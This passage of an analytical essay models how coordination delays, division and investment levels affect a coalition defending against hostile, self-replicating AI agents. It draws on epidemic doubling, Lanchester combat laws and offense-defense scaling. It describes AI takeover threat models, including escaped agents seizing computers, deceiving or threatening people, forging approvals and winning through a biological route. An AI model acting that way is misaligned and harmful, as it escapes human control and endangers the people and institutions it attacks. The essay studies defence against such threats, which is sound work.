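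The time a coalition takes also varies from one crisis to the next, so it can miss a deadline even if its average time is short. If the five bodies in the earlier approval example decided one after another, they would miss the 60-hour deadline about 44 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent if they all considered the response at once. Against a worm as fast as Slammer, which doubled every 8.5 seconds, the deadline would be 85 seconds and both procedures would be too slow.

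Real attacks can't keep doubling, because they run out of vulnerable machines, people to infect or computing power. Suppose growth slows in proportion to the share of vulnerable machines already infected. With 2,000 times as many vulnerable machines as the attack held at detection, the deadline moves only from 60 hours to 66. With 1,100 times as many, it moves to about 80 hours, and with fewer than 1,000 times as many, the attack never outgrows the defenders' capacity. Patching therefore gains little time at first, but enough of it removes the deadline, which supports Hutchins's preference for defences already in place.

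### What makes an attack grow

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of AI agents that acquire computers and set up more agents on them. In the simplest version, each agent makes its own attempts. An attempt takes a time τ and succeeds with probability q, and each success adds κ agents on average. Over the same period, defenders' actions and exhausted budgets remove a fraction μ of the population. The population grows if κq is greater than μ, and it then doubles every

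τ × ln 2 / (κq − μ).

Suppose an attempt takes 6 hours, each agent adds 0.3 agents per attempt on average, and the population loses 10 per cent of its agents in that time. The population then doubles about every 21 hours. If defenders raise the losses to 20 per cent, it doubles every 42 hours, and at 30 per cent it stops growing. Companies can help raise the losses without a joint decision, since each can hunt for agents on its own network.

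The result changes if the agents work together, because a larger group may be more likely to succeed. Suppose each successful joint attempt doubles the population, and 20 per cent of the agents disappear between attempts. If a group of ten succeeds in 10 per cent of its attempts, it gains one agent on average and loses two, so it tends to die out. If a group of 100 succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts, it gains 30 on average and loses 20, so it tends to grow, even though each agent is no more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

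If AI attacks have such a threshold, a few hours' delay matters most when the population is close to it. A small population might die out without a coordinated response, while a slightly larger one could spread across many countries. Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy and don't use it to predict real populations. They assume that computers never become scarce and that larger populations are no easier to detect.

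AI agents already have some of the abilities the model requires. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns that containing such agents will become much harder once they can run on cheap, widely available hardware. They would then be spread across many owners' machines, and no single owner could shut them all down.

However, responding immediately isn't always best. In *Malware Epidemic Effects in a Lanchester Conflict Model*, Draeger and Öttl (2018) simulated two armies fighting while malware spread through their equipment. The malware reversed the result of the battle in a significant fraction of scenarios. But starting countermeasures as early as possible was not always best for the defender, and the most aggressive malware was not always best for the attacker. A coalition with 60 hours to respond may benefit from using some of that time to investigate the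 attack.

### Defeating the defenders one group at a time

Delay also gives an attacker time to deal with members separately. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out in 1914 how much an army could gain by doing this. His model appears in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). Suppose x units fight y equally good ones, and every unit disables enemy units at the same rate k. Then

dx/dt = −ky and dy/dt = −kx,

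and x² − y² stays constant throughout the battle. This is Lanchester's square law. Numbers count twice, because a larger force fires more shots and also divides the enemy's fire among more targets.

An attacker needs 100 units to match 100 defenders who fight together, but only 50 if it meets them in four groups of 25, one after another, because 4 × 25² = 50². It has 43 units left after the first battle, 35 after the second and 25 after the third, which is enough to match the last group. Lanchester gave the example of an army of 50,000 that can match armies of 40,000 and 30,000 if it fights them one after the other. If those two armies combine, they are nearly twice as strong as the army of 50,000. He also calculated that if Britain divided its battle fleet into two equal parts that could not support each other, it would need about 40 per cent more ships for the same strength.

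*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) shows that, in general, splitting a force into N equal groups that fight in turn divides its fighting strength by N. An attacker therefore needs 100/√N units to match 100 defenders split this way, and ten would be enough if the defenders fought one at a time.

Under Lanchester's linear law, dividing a force does not weaken it. Lanchester thought this law described ancient combat, in which each soldier fought one opponent at a time. An attacker would lose 25 units against each of four groups of 25, so it would need 100 units whether or not the groups combined. The same law applies when both sides fire into an area without aiming at individual targets.

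Even under the square law, a coalition doesn't have to unite before the first attack. The table shows the strongest attacker the four groups can match if the survivors unite after some groups have fallen.

| Groups lost before the others unite | Strongest attacker they can match |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| One | 79 |
| Two | 61 |
| Three | 50 |

An attacker that starts with 50 units would have 43 left after beating one group, and would then lose to the other 75 defenders if they combined. An attacker with 80 would win unless all four groups united at the start. Members therefore need to know roughly how strong the attacker is to judge how long they can safely wait.

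An AI that takes over its victims' computers could become stronger as it fights. If it gained 10 units from each group it defeated, an attacker that started with 37 could beat any number of groups of 25, one after another, because it would gain more from each victory than it lost in the fight. The coalition could limit this danger by making captured machines useless to the attacker, for example by revoking their passwords and cutting off their power.

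The square law can also favour the defenders. MacKay points out that if both sides divide their forces in the same way and fight several identical battles at once, the result is the same as in one large battle. If an attacker with 50 units sent 12.5 against each of the four groups at once, it would lose them all and disable only about 13 of the 100 defenders. An AI that attacks every country at once therefore gives up the advantage of fighting them one at a time, unless something other than numbers decides each contest.

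Better fighters can only partly make up for small numbers. Lanchester estimated that a machine-gunner with the firepower of sixteen riflemen could replace only four of them, because the enemy would aim at the gunner all the fire it would otherwise spread over four men. By the same reasoning, ten copies of an AI, each 25 times as effective as a human defender, would be worth 50 ordinary units. They could match the four separate groups but not the united force.

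### Does either law fit an AI attack?

Neither law fits the data well, even for the kind of war it describes. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, tested several versions against daily data from these two battles, among the largest of the Second World War, and found that none of the basic laws fitted particularly well or consistently did better than the others. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) also rejects both the square and the linear law for that campaign. This may be partly because a large battle consists of many smaller fights, which can follow different laws, a point that the Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) repeats from an earlier study. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes the poor fit to chance events.

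Lanchester expected the square law to suit air combat, because many aircraft can attack one from all sides. But Horwood, MacKay and Price found that data from various air campaigns did not fit the law. Results depended instead on which side was attacking. MacKay also cites an analysis of many battles in which strength rose with roughly the 0.7th power of numbers. Taken literally, this means that defeating four groups of 25 in turn would take 181 units, while defeating a single group of 100 would take only 100. More likely, the equations leave out too much, such as terrain and surprise.

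Cyberattacks fit the equations even less well. An agent that breaks into a hospital doesn't usually have to destroy an equal number of defending agents, and it can use the same software flaw against a thousand hospitals with no extra effort. Draeger and Öttl used Lanchester's equations only for the physical fighting and modelled the malware as an epidemic. The square law may be a reasonable approximation when attackers can combine against one target, such as when thousands of machines flood a single website with traffic. Defenders could also gain from concentrating their forces if a bank's security staff could move to a hospital under attack, though they would need the hospital's permission.

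Physical attacks by drones or robots come closest to Lanchester's assumptions, if each machine can find a new target after hitting the last. These attacks would probably also depend on ammunition, factories and communications, which the equations ignore.

Concentration has little meaning in a biological attack, because a pathogen doesn't attack countries one after another. The doubling model fits better, with growth limited by the number of people who can still catch the disease. Division would still matter, because a country that failed to contain an outbreak could reinfect its neighbours, and countries might compete for the same vaccines.

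In cyber and biological attacks, division among the defenders probably does more harm by slowing their response and leaving some of them exposed than by letting the attacker concentrate its forces.

### When attackers and defenders both invest more

Even if AI makes both attackers and defenders far more capable, the balance may change. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and searches for software flaws. In both cases, when the two sides increase their investments together, the increase first favours the attacker and later the defender.

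Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, both sides search for them at random, and the attacker can use only those the defenders haven't found. If each side finds 10, the attacker has about 9 usable flaws. If each finds 50, it has about 25, and if each finds 90, it has about 9 again. If each finds all 100, it has none. The number rises at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws, then falls because the defenders leave fewer for the attacker to find alone.

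Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone who wants the flaws patched as one defender, so their result assumes that defenders coordinate. Suppose there are 100 flaws, ten companies each find nine different ones, and the attacker finds 90. If the companies share their discoveries and fix the flaws everywhere, the attacker has about 9 usable ones. If each company fixes only the flaws it found, the same amount of searching leaves the attacker with about 82 to use against any one of them. A coalition that doesn't share may therefore remain in the range where progress favours the attacker, even though its members' combined effort should have taken them past it.

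The same pattern appears in an invasion, where an attacker can concentrate on the weakest part of a front until the defender has enough troops to cover all of it. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany bypassed in 1940 by going through Belgium. France had not extended the line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defence would plausibly have done better if both sides had spent twice as much.

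The shift towards defence is certain only under four conditions. Full protection at any one point must stop an attack there, and defenders must be able to afford it everywhere. Attackers must be able to exploit the gaps until defenders reach that level. An attack that fails at every point must also fail as a whole. A coalition, like the landowners on Hirshleifer's island, may never protect every point, however much it spends in total.

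Some kinds of attack may always become more effective as both sides add weapons. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and nine in ten interceptors hit, one missile gets through out of 10, and 100 get through out of 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could launch enough interceptors at once to stop every missile, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Drones can hover and attack several targets in turn, so defensive swarms might eventually gain the advantage, but this is far from certain.

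For software flaws, AI might help defenders sooner than the basic model implies. If both sides use similar tools, they may find the same flaws, leaving fewer that only the attacker knows. But defenders have to repair flaws faster than programmers create new ones. These models all cover a single round in which both sides use everything they have, so they leave out reinforcements and later attempts. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspected that adding more rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern, but they had not explored this in depth.

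### Could well-behaved AIs stop hostile ones?

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that powerful, well-behaved AIs might fail to stop hostile ones. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AIs enough to let them act, and the good AIs may lack resources. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The remaining options are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building general AI, or relying on friendly AIs that people can no longer correct. Byrnes thinks people are unlikely to adopt them.

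This argument is conceptual, and some parts are stronger than others. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models suggest that attack won't be easier than defence at every level of investment or in every kind of conflict. The problem of trust is harder to avoid. An AI that works out a response in a minute saves little time if ten governments then spend days deciding whether to trust it. They would have the same reasons to hesitate as with Leventov's guardian AI, but could avoid some of the delay by authorising limited, reversible actions in advance.

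Other AI safety researchers argue that a defence fails entirely if the attacker can win in any one domain that is enough for takeover. Strong cybersecurity and reliable power stations would not prevent a takeover if an AI could force everyone to surrender with a biological weapon. They also argue that AIs working for defenders would have to obey the law, while a hostile AI could steal money, occupy other people's servers and threaten or deceive anyone who might help it.

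If a domain is sufficient for takeover, then almost by definition an attacker needs to win only there. It is harder to say how many such domains exist and how many steps an attacker must complete in each. Suppose there are five routes to takeover, each with four steps, and the attacker has a 50 per cent chance at each step. If the chances are independent, the attacker succeeds on at least one route about 28 per cent of the time. If defenders reduce the chance at each step to 30 per cent, that falls to 4 per cent. Extra obstacles on each route can therefore make up for having many routes to defend.

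These obstacles often need little coordination. A laboratory that refuses a suspicious order for dangerous genetic material can stop an attack without the consent of a bank or a foreign ministry. But the steps of an attack may not be independent. An AI that has taken over a government's communications might forge approvals for several later steps, and one that can persuade people in one institution can probably persuade people in others. Somebody also has to notice if one of the five routes has no obstacles, and it may be no coalition member's job to do so.

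The law can delay defenders. If a court takes 24 hours to authorise access to a company's servers, an attack that doubles every 6 hours becomes 16 times as large in the meantime. But the law also gives defenders access that the attacker would have to steal. A government can inspect a factory, call up soldiers or order a data centre to disconnect a customer, and it can work openly with the owners of the affected machines. Legislatures can grant emergency powers before an attack, although those powers might themselves threaten citizens.

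Defenders would probably start with far more money, people and computers than a newly escaped AI, but how much this helps depends on when they use them. In the doubling model, a thousand times as much containment capacity gains only another 60 hours once the attack is under way. The same resources could do much more if used earlier to remove software flaws, stockpile vaccines or limit what any one machine can control. Drexler's prepared world depends on this head start, and a coalition loses part of it whenever its members delay agreeing on what to prepare.

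### When overhead is decisive, costly or negligible

Coordination overhead is decisive if a single well-run organisation would have won and the coalition loses. Suppose the single organisation needs 12 hours to respond and the coalition needs 27.4, and either can contain an attack that has grown up to a thousandfold. The coalition then loses because of its overhead only if the attack doubles about every 1.2 to 2.7 hours. Both would respond too late to a faster attack, and both would contain a slower one. If the coalition's members approve the response one after another and need 60 hours, the upper end of that range rises to 6 hours.

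Division can be decisive without such rapid growth. The attacker must be able to defeat members separately, and the others must be unable or unwilling to join in until it is too strong for them. This is more likely if the attacker gains strength from each victory and can hide how dangerous it is, and less likely if it has high coordination costs of its own.

Overhead that delays the coalition does harm, but the coalition can survive if it still acts in time to contain the attack. If the attack doubles every 6 hours, it is 4 times its original size after 12 hours and 24 times after 27.4 hours, so a coalition that responds at the later time has about six times as much to clean up. The coalition may also lose a member and still win if the rest unite soon enough. Recovery then depends on whether the damage is reversible. A company can restore its records from a backup, but a late response to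 a pathogen means more people die, even if the coalition survives.

Overhead is negligible when the attack is slow or when the important defences, such as patches already installed, don't need a joint decision. If the attack doubles every five days, the coalition's extra 15 hours let it grow only about 9 per cent larger. Overhead also doesn't change who wins if the attacker is stronger than all the defenders combined.
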